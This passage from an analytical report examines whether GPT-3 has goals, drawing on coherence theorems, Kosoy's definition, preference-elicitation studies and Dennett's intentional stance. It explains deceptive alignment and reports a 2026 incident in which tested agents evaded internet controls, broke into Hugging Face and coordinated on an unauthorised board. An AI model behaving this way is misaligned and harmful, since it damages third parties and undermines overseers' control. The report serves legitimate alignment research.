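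A third possibility on Christiano's list was to put the model inside a loop that predicts the consequences of many actions and picks the best, as the paperclip program does. The person who had asked the question found this one easy to understand.

Developers can also train a language model further by reinforcement learning. According to Christiano, this might strengthen one of the other behaviours, for example by getting the model to imitate an agent who would earn a very high reward, or it might create goal-directed behaviour from scratch. A commenter on the Alignment Forum described the effect as a matter of degree. In the commenter's view, a pure predictor is already somewhat goal-directed because it has to simulate people with goals, but its training makes it cover everything people might write. Rewarding a model's best outputs makes the model more goal-directed and its outputs better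 but less varied.

In all these cases, someone uses or trains the model for more than plain prediction, or the goals belong to whoever it imitates. In the remaining route on the list, prediction itself could produce a model that plans. Christiano started from the fact that any text predictor has limited capacity and must allocate it. In a detective story, for example, it might work on the suspect's alibi or the layout of the house, and it can't keep every detail for later. Training could build in fixed habits for allocating capacity, but a program that estimates where each option would lead, and chooses accordingly, should do better across many kinds of text. Gradient descent favours whatever predicts better, so it would tend to favour this kind of planning.

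Christiano feared that such planning could extend beyond its original use in unpredictable ways. The model might come to pursue a goal other than prediction, and keep predicting well only because this serves that goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. It would be especially worrying because the model would have the same reason to do well on safety tests. He considered it significantly more speculative than the dangers of reinforcement learning or an outer loop, and wrote that nobody had yet seen concerning examples. A realistic account would also have to explain how perhaps billions of separate parts inside a network carry out the planning, and he did not claim to be able to explain this.

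If Christiano is right, training on text does select for planning, so Ngo's principle that agency won't arise without selection no longer supports the forecast about larger models. A defender of the forecast can reply that deciding which part of a story to work on is very different from having preferences about the world. Another participant in the thread similarly distinguished chess programs, which already choose moves by their consequences but consider only legal moves, from dangerous systems, which treat everything in the world as a possible means to their ends. Christiano explains why the narrow kind of planning might appear in a predictor, but says much less about how it would become the broad kind.

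Not everyone in the thread shared his concern about pure prediction. One answer claimed that nobody expected a model trained only to predict the next word to seek power, even a GPT-5, and that the danger came from combining language models with reinforcement learning. Another gave the hypothetical example of a translation system that steers conversations towards the weather because it translates weather talk well. GPT-3's training could not have rewarded this kind of self-fulfilling prediction.

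### What developers built after GPT-3

Developers soon did more than make GPT-3 bigger. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 successor, first to predict text and then to follow instructions, partly by rewarding answers that people preferred. By 2026, developers were training leading models with much more reinforcement learning, and the models could run code and use other software. The person who had asked Christiano the question returned to the thread that year and wrote that it now seemed "blindingly obvious" how people could turn language models into agents.

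According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity test, and they got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

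Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. Ngo had suggested in 2020 that a group of AIs could be more agentic than its members, and such coordination makes that possibility easier to take seriously.

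The incident also bears on Garfinkel's hope that people will catch problems during development. CyberScoop's article *OpenAI* reported that the company found the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, and that it called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Garfinkel was right that a problem could appear before the disaster, but this did not prevent the attack.

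This evidence is consistent with the forecast that larger models will lack goals if developers train them only to predict text, because OpenAI had not trained these agents that way. But it shows that the forecast was no longer very reassuring. Even if it was true, it no longer described the most capable systems that companies were building, and those systems could pursue ends that nobody had given them.

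The attack is also poor evidence about base models like GPT-3. The behaviour might have come from human text, from the rewards in the agents' later training, or from the way OpenAI set up the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes how researchers could start to separate these explanations. METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. Removing parts of the training data and checking whether the behaviour changes would also help.

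## Judging GPT-3 by whether its choices are coherent

To settle whether GPT-3 had goals, we need a test that applies to the base model itself, because evidence about the agents of 2026 can't answer that question. One candidate, from decision theory, is to check whether a system's choices fit together as they would if it were pursuing a goal, regardless of how the system works.

### Why incoherent choices are costly

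In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo examined an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment. Suppose an agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. It has spent $150 to end up where it started. If it really prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, a ticket seller can keep selling it the same trips until its money runs out.

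John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences amount to maximising a utility function. Their theorem is about lotteries, which give a probability to each possible outcome, and it has four conditions:

- **Completeness:** between any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
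- **Independence:** mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers.

An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it had a utility function U and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility:

EU(L) = Σᵢ pᵢ · U(oᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome oᵢ.

Yudkowsky added that a strong enough optimising process should find any easy alternative that would clearly do better, so it should remove any incoherence that people could predict. A very capable AI would therefore look to us like a utility maximiser. If utility maximisers are dangerous when their utility functions are slightly wrong, we have a reason to worry about advanced AI before anyone builds it.

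### A utility function for every behaviour

Shah objected in December 2018 that any policy looks like a utility maximiser under some utility function. For every policy, there is a function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy takes action a after the history so far, h, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns 1 at every step, which is the maximum. A robot that only twitches maximises utility in this sense, and so does an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". Nobody can exploit either of them the way the ticket seller exploits the traveller.

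Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems. He also expected most systems that explicitly compute a utility function to be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple for a program to represent it explicitly. But these expectations depend on facts about developers and their methods that don't follow from the theorem.

Ngo looked for a version of coherence that some behaviour would fail to meet. The theorem is about hypothetical choices at a single moment, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about behaviour over time, so connecting them requires defining an outcome. If an outcome is the entire history of the universe, no behaviour is incoherent, because the traveller may like histories that contain a round trip. If an outcome is the state of the world at one instant, the round trip does look incoherent, but this definition also excludes goals that people really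 have. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any single moment would not show whether they succeeded.

Even under the second definition, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older, remember the trip, and may be sunburned. People usually ignore such differences, but the theorem includes no rule for which ones to ignore. Ngo concluded that it was better to stop using formal coherence to predict real-world behaviour and to use Shah's openly subjective idea of goal-directedness instead. He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident in his two definitions but stood by the post's general argument.

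### Coherence as a pressure

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepted Shah's construction but thought people drew too much from it. The construction shows that coherence alone rules out no behaviour, but coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

She also argued that whether a system is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour. In one example, an assistant bot agrees to buy you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You end up paying $6 for less than you could have had for $5. If the bot wants you to have a good membership and to keep your money, but weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is doing badly by its own standards, even though an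 onlooker could invent a utility function that makes the sequence optimal. The bot, its maker and its user would then all have a reason to correct the inconsistency.

Grace described three ways this pressure could work. A system might reform its own preferences, the process that creates it might favour coherence, or coherent systems might outcompete incoherent ones. She guessed that a reformed system would usually resemble the original. If a creature is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to end up wanting something unrelated, such as to ride a dolphin. It will also waste less, so it will more effectively pursue what it already wanted.

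She didn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also wrote that coherence arguments "don't obviously even apply to" a creature that has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

GPT-3 may be that kind of system, so Grace's reply doesn't settle its case. The three routes also look weak for GPT-3. The model couldn't change its own parameters while running. Its training graded predictions, not the effects of the text, so it didn't directly penalise a system for making circular choices. If anything, training rewarded accurate imitation of incoherence, since predicting the diary of someone who keeps changing gym memberships means predicting the next bad decision. Competition could lead developers to replace a model that contradicts itself, but this would affect GPT-3's successors more than GPT-3.

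### GPT-3 as a forecaster and as a chooser of text

None of these writers worked through the coherence test for GPT-3, so the example below is this report's own.

Suppose that after some passage the next token is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and that GPT-3 has learned these probabilities. We can treat the network as a forecaster whose action is to report a pair of probabilities. Let its utility be the log score, which is the training penalty with the sign reversed. The average scores for two possible reports are:

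- Reporting (0.7, 0.3): 0.7 · ln 0.7 + 0.3 · ln 0.3 ≈ −0.611
- Reporting (0.9, 0.1): 0.7 · ln 0.9 + 0.3 · ln 0.1 ≈ −0.765

The honest report does better. If the true probabilities are p and the report is q, the average utility falls short of the maximum by Σ p · ln(p/q), which is zero only when q equals p. Because only one report maximizes this utility function, GPT-3 passes the coherence test nontrivially to the extent that its probabilities are accurate. But a table of letter frequencies can pass the same test on a simpler prediction task, and few people would say that the table has goals.

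We can treat GPT-3 and its sampling loop as one system that chooses text. It picks A 70% of the time and B 30%, so its expected utility is 0.7 · U(A) + 0.3 · U(B). If one option has higher utility, the system would do better by always picking it, so its behaviour is optimal only if U(A) = U(B).

The problem gets worse with the full vocabulary. GPT-3 gives every token at least a tiny probability, so its utility function has to rank all tokens equally at every position, and therefore all texts of a given length. Such a function ranks a good proof no higher than gibberish, and random typing would maximize it as well as GPT-3 does.

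A desire for variety, for instance three Bs in every ten draws, would be a poor explanation for independent sampling. A system with that goal would keep count of its draws, because sampling independently produces exactly three Bs only about 27% of the time.

If a user sets the loop to take the most probable token every time, the system always picks A, which fits a utility function that ranks A above B, even though the network's parameters haven't changed. Whether "GPT-3" meets the coherence criterion therefore depends on whether its action is a report or a token, and on which loop is included.

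### Goals about outputs and goals about the world

The forecaster's utility function is simple and rules out almost every alternative, but it may still be the wrong kind of function to count as a goal. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah wanted to count something like "human well-being" as a goal but not "pick actions that start with the letter A". Unlike well-being, which is a condition of the world, the letter rule is about the system's own output. Shah admitted he didn't know how to distinguish the two in theory.

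One commenter suggested that a goal must not depend on how the system's actions are represented. If someone renames the action "accelerate" as "speed up", the letter-A agent stops choosing it, even though its effects are the same. A system that cares about well-being has no reason to change its choice.

"Predict the next token" doesn't fit neatly into either category. During training, a prediction succeeds by matching the actual next token, which is a fact outside the network. If engineers renumber the tokens consistently in the text and the output, the same predictions still succeed, so the goal passes the commenter's test. But the text is already fixed, so the network can do better only by changing its own output. Unlike wanting people to be well, wanting to match a fixed text gives a system no reason to change the world.

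When the loop generates new text, there is no actual next token to match until the loop draws one. If prediction is still GPT-3's goal, its target might be the token that would have come next if a person had written the passage. The network's output can't affect what that token would have been. Or the target might be the token the loop draws, in which case the network could succeed every time by giving a single token a probability of 1. GPT-3 usually spread its probabilities over many tokens, which fits the first reading better.

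Goals about a system's own outputs aren't always harmless, though. A robot whose motors run on random numbers will twitch until it breaks, but a robot whose goal is to twitch as many times as possible over the next century has a reason to protect itself and stockpile spare parts. A system with the goal of keeping its prediction error low over the next century would have a similar reason to control the text it receives, although GPT-3's training never rewarded that.

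### Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a formal definition that excludes contrived utility functions by counting their complexity against them. In its simpler form, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g, where g is greater than 0, if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′:

if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

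The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the policy we are judging, and π′ is any policy we compare it with, including π itself.
- ζ is a set of probabilistic beliefs about how the environment responds to actions.
- U rates whole histories of actions and observations, and E_ζπ[U] is the expected utility of following π if those beliefs are right.
- K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something.
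- ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, a form of the universal prior that worried Kokotajlo, applied here to environments.
- D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀. Kosoy used it as a measure of the complexity of the beliefs.

A policy scores highly if a fairly simple goal and fairly simple beliefs set a task that only much more complicated policies can do as well. Suppose the goal and beliefs take 2,000 bits between them, and the shortest policy that does at least as well as π takes 50,000. Then g is 48,000 for that goal and those beliefs. Shah's construction gets almost nothing, because his utility function contains a complete description of the policy, so K(U) is about as large as K(π). (Simplicity also matters for the explanatory criteria.)

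The definition also sets an upper limit on GPT-3's goal-directed intelligence, though this calculation is also not Kosoy's. GPT-3's own policy does exactly as well as itself, so it can serve as π′, and the condition then requires that K(π) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g. Neither D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) nor K(U) can be negative, so g can't exceed K(π). GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, and the program that runs the network adds comparatively little, so g is at most about 2.8 trillion bits. The true limit may be lower, because the training procedure and a compressed copy of the training text might together be a shorter description of the same network.

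The ceiling rules out what Kosoy called perfect goal-directedness, which requires g to be infinite. We can conclude little else from it, because the actual score depends on the shortest policy that does at least as well as GPT-3 for a given goal. No general method can compute the length of the shortest program for a task, and a shorter policy that nobody has thought of could bring the score close to zero.

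This form of the definition also does not count running time, so the rival could be a short program that takes longer than the age of the universe to produce a word. Kosoy's other version counts time, memory and the work of preparing a policy in advance, for example by training it. This deals with such slow rivals, but Kosoy still listed the difficulty of evaluating g as an open problem.

### Attempts to measure coherence

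Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), looked for a definition of goal-directedness that would be easier to calculate. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than others. They tested their idea in small Markov decision processes, artificial worlds in which a system moves between states and earns a reward for each move.

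One can generate a policy in such a world by picking a random action for each state, or by drawing a random reward between −1 and 1 for every move and then finding the best policy for those rewards. The second method more often produces policies that are optimal for many reward functions, and Xu and Rivera regarded such policies as more coherent. They proposed definitions of coherence based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few places.

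*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* acknowledges that even this is hard to calculate directly. There are too many reward functions to check, and a tiny change in one can change the best policy. The paper also explores how to extend the approach to language models. For GPT-3, the states would be all the texts that fit in its context window. The mathematical model assumes one fixed action in each state, but GPT-3 with ordinary sampling can take different actions in the same state.

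Researchers can also ask a model what it prefers. This avoids one of Ngo's difficulties, because they can return a language model to exactly the same state by giving it the same text again. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave the model two outcomes at a time and asked it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated questions with the order of the outcomes reversed and combined the answers.

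They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The predicted probability that a language model prefers x to y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the difference between the means, relative to the noise, into a probability. If the mean is 1 for x and 0 for the other option, and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

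More capable models gave more coherent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the traveller's. The utility that more capable models gave to a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

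Mazeika and colleagues also tested models on 20 small scenarios in which some situations made a good final outcome more likely than others did. Larger models tended to value the earlier situations as means to the later ones. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the models weren't just responding to the words in the descriptions. The researchers took their results as evidence that value systems had emerged in language models.

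Reversing the order of the options keeps a bias toward one position from looking like a preference between outcomes, but it can make that bias look like indifference. A model that answers "A" to every question will choose each outcome half the time, so it will appear indifferent between the kayak and the asteroid. That model is almost exactly Shah's agent that always picks the option labelled "A". Milder versions of this bias are common. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a study of choices between investment portfolios, reports that all but one of the open-weight models favoured the first option to some degree. Transitivity was still high, from 0.957 to 1.000, but adding a third portfolio that was strictly worse than another option systematically changed the models' relative preference between the original two.

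Other researchers have reproduced the basic finding with newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, across seven models and four subjects (religions, animals, countries and policies). But the paper also describes a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. This gap matters because the coherence argument is about what a system does, not just which option it names.

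Rare cycles don't guarantee a single underlying ranking either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter test called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model prefers x to y 80% of the time and y to z 70% of the time, it should prefer x to z at least 80% of the time. If it preferred x to z only 60% of the time, it would fail the test without creating a cycle. The researchers found significant violations in every model and dataset they tested, and the violations remained when they kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. They concluded that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise could explain the answers.

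These violations don't directly refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because it allows some utilities to be noisier than others. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.25, 0.25 and 4. The formula gives a 99.8% preference for the first over the second and 60% for the second over the third, but only 69% for the first over the third. These preferences fail the stricter test even though a single ranking produced all three. Still, the violations are a reason not to treat a good fit as proof that a language model has one stable set of values.

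The researchers did not identify any of the models behind the results above as a base model. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Mazeika and colleagues examined in some detail, had received further training to act as assistants, as had GPT-5.4-mini, one of the seven models in the replication. Their coherence might come from predicting text, from the later training, or from both.

Even if someone found equally coherent answers in GPT-3, it would be unclear whose preferences they reflected. Mazeika and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct simulate the preferences of American politicians, and fitted separate utilities for each one. People's preferences are usually fairly consistent, so a good predictor should give each simulated character fairly consistent preferences too. By porby's standard, only a ranking that persisted from prompt to prompt would be evidence of GPT-3's own goals.

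## Judging GPT-3 by whether goals explain its behaviour

Every behaviour fits some utility function, so fitting one doesn't make a system goal-directed. Under explanatory criteria, a system counts as goal-directed if attributing goals and beliefs to it predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism does.

### Dennett's three stances

The comparison goes back to Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do:

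- **The physical stance** applies the laws of physics to whatever the thing consists of. It works well for a rock sliding down a slope.
- **The design stance** assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Most people predict their computers this way, and it fails if someone drops the computer into liquid helium.
- **The intentional stance** treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

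For people, the last of these is usually easy. Nearly everyone wants food, comfort and survival, and people mostly learn the facts that matter to them. If a group discusses AI in a pub while a football match is on television, those who care only about AI will remember the conversation but not the score.

Dennett thought that to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable in this way. On his view, even a thermostat has a few, such as the belief that the room is too cold. But if someone connects the same device to a water tank, that belief becomes one about the water level being too low. Such reinterpretation gets harder as a system gains more ways to sense and affect its surroundings, and Dennett saw no sharp line between the thermostat and us. GPT-3 is hard to place on this scale because its only connection to the world is text, but it responds to far finer differences in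 text than a thermostat does in temperature.

### Koch's reading and Shah's reply

Jack Koch, writing as jbkjr in 2021, went back to Dennett's text and found points that matter for AI alignment but are missing from Wikipedia's summary of the intentional stance. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict human society particle by particle. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us to predict what we do, so whether the intentional stance is worth taking depends on the observer. But how well it works for a given observer is objective, and the Martians would miss a real pattern.

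Koch concluded that there is no fact about whether something "is" an agent beyond how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given what people know about it. He thought people should ask that question about particular systems instead of arguing about whether future AI systems will be agents. If GPT-N, a hypothetical later model, seems very agent-like with the right prompt, and nobody can explain its behaviour as text prediction or by tracing what happens in the network, then in his view "GPT-N with that prompting really is an agent".

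On this view, the verdict applies to the model together with a prompt, and it can change when someone finds a better explanation, even though the model stays the same. The verdict also depends on how much the design stance can explain alone. If we know that GPT-3 continues text, we can predict that it will probably follow the start of a recipe with more of the recipe. But to predict how it will continue an angry letter, we have to imagine what the letter's writer wants. We are then taking the design stance towards the model and the intentional stance towards a simulated character.

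In a comment on Koch's essay, Shah mostly agreed with its account of what people mean by agency, but thought this account could not support arguments about AI risk. Those arguments involve predicting that an AI will do something new and catastrophic. The intentional stance may have predicted the AI's behaviour well so far, but none of the situations anyone observed involved human extinction, so Shah questioned why it should keep working in one that does. He wrote that someone who accepts Dennett's definition should conclude that "AI risk wasn't actually about agency".

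Koch replied that we can require an intentional description to predict behaviour in new situations as well as familiar ones. To know whether it will, we need further assumptions about how the system works inside and what its training favours. Shah agreed. The intentional stance can still serve as a definition of agency, but anyone who uses it to show that GPT-3's successors are dangerous or safe needs a separate reason why the pattern will continue.

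### Which explanation is simpler?

Dennett's criterion needs a way to decide when one explanation is better than another, and a LessWrong contributor named Ronny suggested simplicity. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's point that every behaviour maximises some utility function, but Ronny thought Shah had missed a connection between coherence and goals. Ronny proposed asking whether utility maximisation is the best or simplest explanation of what a system does. Shah's all-purpose utility function fails this test because it is about as long as a description of the system's mechanism. By contrast, "It wants to win at chess" is much shorter than a chess program and still predicts a good deal of the program's behaviour.

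*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already turned a similar idea into a calculation. In the paper, "devices" map inputs directly to outputs, while "agents" choose outputs to maximise some function. The paper compares the two kinds of explanation using a triangle that moves one square at a time in a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons.

A device in this grid chooses its next move from two facts: what is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are 24 combinations, and so about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent has one of four goals, each of which is to reach a particular balloon. Both kinds can make mistakes at some unknown rate. Orseau and colleagues gave agents and devices a probability of one half each before seeing the path, and then applied Bayes' rule:

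P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the triangle's moves if it is an agent, averaged over the possible goals and error rates, and M_d is the corresponding average for devices. It is easier to compare −ln M_g and −ln M_d, which are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The hypothesis with the lower value explains the moves better.

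| Path | Device cost | Agent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The odds are hundreds of millions to one that the circling triangle is a device, and about 940 to one that the triangle going straight to a balloon is an agent. The triangle that takes a wasteful route also counts as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident.

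The method gives a 92% probability that the random path came from a device, but this doesn't mean that the device account explains the path. Guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would give a log loss of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6 nats, which is lower than the loss for either account. The method only compares the explanations that someone has supplied.

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Describing this movement took 64.49 nats if the triangle was treated as a device and 92.14 if it was treated as an agent with a single fixed goal, so the test favoured the device description. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent figure fell to 30.30 and the test favoured the agent description instead. How freely to let an agent change goals is a serious question for GPT-3, whose apparent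 goals can change with every prompt.

*Agents and Devices* also discusses the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. Describing its mechanism would mostly mean listing a huge number of weights, but it is easy to say that it wants to win at Go. Saying that GPT-3 wants to predict text leaves more unexplained. The rules of Go are short, and together with the goal they determine which moves are best, at least in principle, but no short set of rules determines what people will write next. An account of GPT-3 as an agent that wants to predict text therefore also has to include what it knows about human writing, which makes up most of the account's length.

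### An illustration with 100 tokens

Orseau and colleagues didn't test language models, so this example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose someone gives GPT-3 the opening of a letter about an animal shelter, and the sampling loop draws 100 more tokens. We could explain the result by treating GPT-3 as a device that continues the prompt in the same style, or as an agent that wants to persuade the reader to donate.

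An observer uses each account to assign a probability to every token. The device account has a log loss of 2.3 nats per token, which corresponds to giving each actual token a probability of about 10%. The agent account has a log loss of 2.4 nats per token, or a probability of about 9%. Over 100 tokens, the totals are 230 and 240 nats. The evidence therefore favours the device account by 10 nats, or about 22,000 to one, even though the two accounts predict any single token almost equally well.

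This decides between the two accounts only if the observer began with no preference. One common rule halves the prior weight of an explanation for each extra bit in its description. If the agent account is 20 bits shorter, it starts ahead by about a million to one, which is 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9 nats. It is then ahead by 3.9 nats overall, or about 48 to one. The device account would catch up after about 139 tokens if it kept gaining 0.1 nats on each.

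The 20 bits depend on the language in which the observer writes the descriptions. "Wants to persuade" is short in English because English speakers already know what persuasion is. Orseau and colleagues discussed a related difficulty. If the prior ignores computing time, a device description can contain a planning program, so describing any agent as a device lengthens the description by only a fixed amount. If the prior penalises devices for computing time but lets agents find their best action without penalty, nearly everything may look like an agent. They suggested compensating by, for example, counting the length of the agent's goal twice.

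Anyone with access to GPT-3's parameters could also predict its output better than either account by running a copy of the network, which gives the exact probabilities that the loop used. But the copy takes 2.8 trillion bits to describe. If its average loss were 2.0 nats per token, its better predictions would make up for its extra length over the style account only after about 6.5 trillion tokens of output, more than twenty times as much text as GPT-3 trained on. The most accurate account is therefore far from the simplest. Someone with a copy is in roughly the position of Dennett's Martians, able to predict GPT-3 without mentioning goals or understanding why it writes what it does.

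### How the prompt changes the verdict

A different prompt can reverse the result, even with the same parameters. If the text begins as an urgent fundraising appeal, the persuasion account might need 2.2 nats per token and the style account 2.3, so 100 tokens would favour the agent by 10 nats. If it begins as a dictionary entry, the persuasion account might need 3.0 and the style account 2.2, so 100 tokens would favour the device by 80 nats.

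Koch could accept both verdicts because he was judging the model together with its prompt. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-3 itself has the goal of persuading people has to add up the results. The appeal and the dictionary entry together favour the device by 70 nats, and more dictionary entries would widen the gap.

A defender of the agent account could let the goal vary, as Orseau and colleagues did with the balloons. GPT-3's goal would then be whatever the apparent writer of the prompt wants. But a good account of how GPT-3 continues a prompt's style also has to include the writer's purposes, or it will predict fundraising letters badly. Once both accounts include those purposes, they assign nearly the same probabilities to nearly every text. More output then gives little reason to favour either account, so the verdict depends mostly on the prior. This is a large part of why the explanatory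 criterion gives no clear answer for GPT-3.

### Seeing goals too easily, and not knowing which to look for

People are quick to attribute minds to machines that talk. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. Some users treated it as if it understood them, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes conversational systems as a particularly clear case of a wider habit, in which even simple moving shapes can seem to have goals.

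The ELIZA effect is a reason to distrust impressions of agency, but Dennett's criterion is whether attributing goals to a system successfully predicts its behaviour. ELIZA does badly on this criterion because a short list of rules predicts its replies better than any goal does. Nobody has such a list for GPT-3, but people who found the model agent-like in 2020 usually thought of a motive only after reading its output. A fair test would require them to write down the motive, and the probabilities it implies for different outputs, before seeing the text.

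*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argues that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining language models. Knowing about chips and network layers hardly helps anyone write a good prompt, and the post claims that people can't in practice tell the best models' output from human writing. This is a better argument for treating the simulated writer as an agent than for treating the model as one. The post was also about systems at the level of GPT-4, and one commenter thought even those had "shocking gaps", where the intentional stance suddenly stops predicting what the model does, as when it makes things up.

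Another commenter pointed out that nobody expects a thermostat to make long-term plans just because it "wants" the room to be warm. People use one version of the intentional stance for thermostats and another for humans, and the two lead to different predictions. If so, we learn little from the claim that the stance applies to GPT-3 until someone works out which version applies.

Ngo objected that the stance depends on knowing in advance what a system is likely to want. We know this for people and animals, but not for a large neural network. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) develops the same difficulty using a dog and some unattended food. Because we can safely assume that the dog likes food, we can work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and many combinations fit the same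 behaviour. For example, GPT-3's letter about the shelter could come from a wish to raise money and a belief that sad stories work, or from a wish to make fun of such letters and a belief that they contain sad stories.

A language model's training objective is an obvious candidate for its goal. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* proposes that, broadly speaking, the model's goal is to model text, much as the goal of humans is to reproduce. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* uses almost the same comparison to argue the opposite. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but animals don't particularly think about that, and we predict their behaviour better by assuming that they want to eat, flee, fight and mate. Ngo's distinction between a design objective and a system's own goal supports the second view. It also means that researchers can't simply infer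 the right hypotheses about GPT-3 from its training procedure. In the balloon grid, the researchers supplied all four possible goals. If every goal tested on GPT-3 predicts its behaviour badly, the right one may not have been tested.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a score that doesn't require a list of rival devices. They compare the goal-based prediction with random guessing. For a single decision with n options, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is:

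MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n) ]

Here, s is what the system observes and d is what it does. The policy π_β models something that pursues U with strength β and is otherwise as random as possible, so it gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, s]). At β = 0, all options are equally likely. The "maximum entropy" in maximum entropy goal-directedness refers to making the policy as random as possible.

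Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 2, which makes the model predict 80% too. The model's average log probability is then 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing would average ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative, so consistent avoidance counts as goal-directed too.

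MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. They also found that optimal behaviour in a small grid scored lower when the target was larger, since hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

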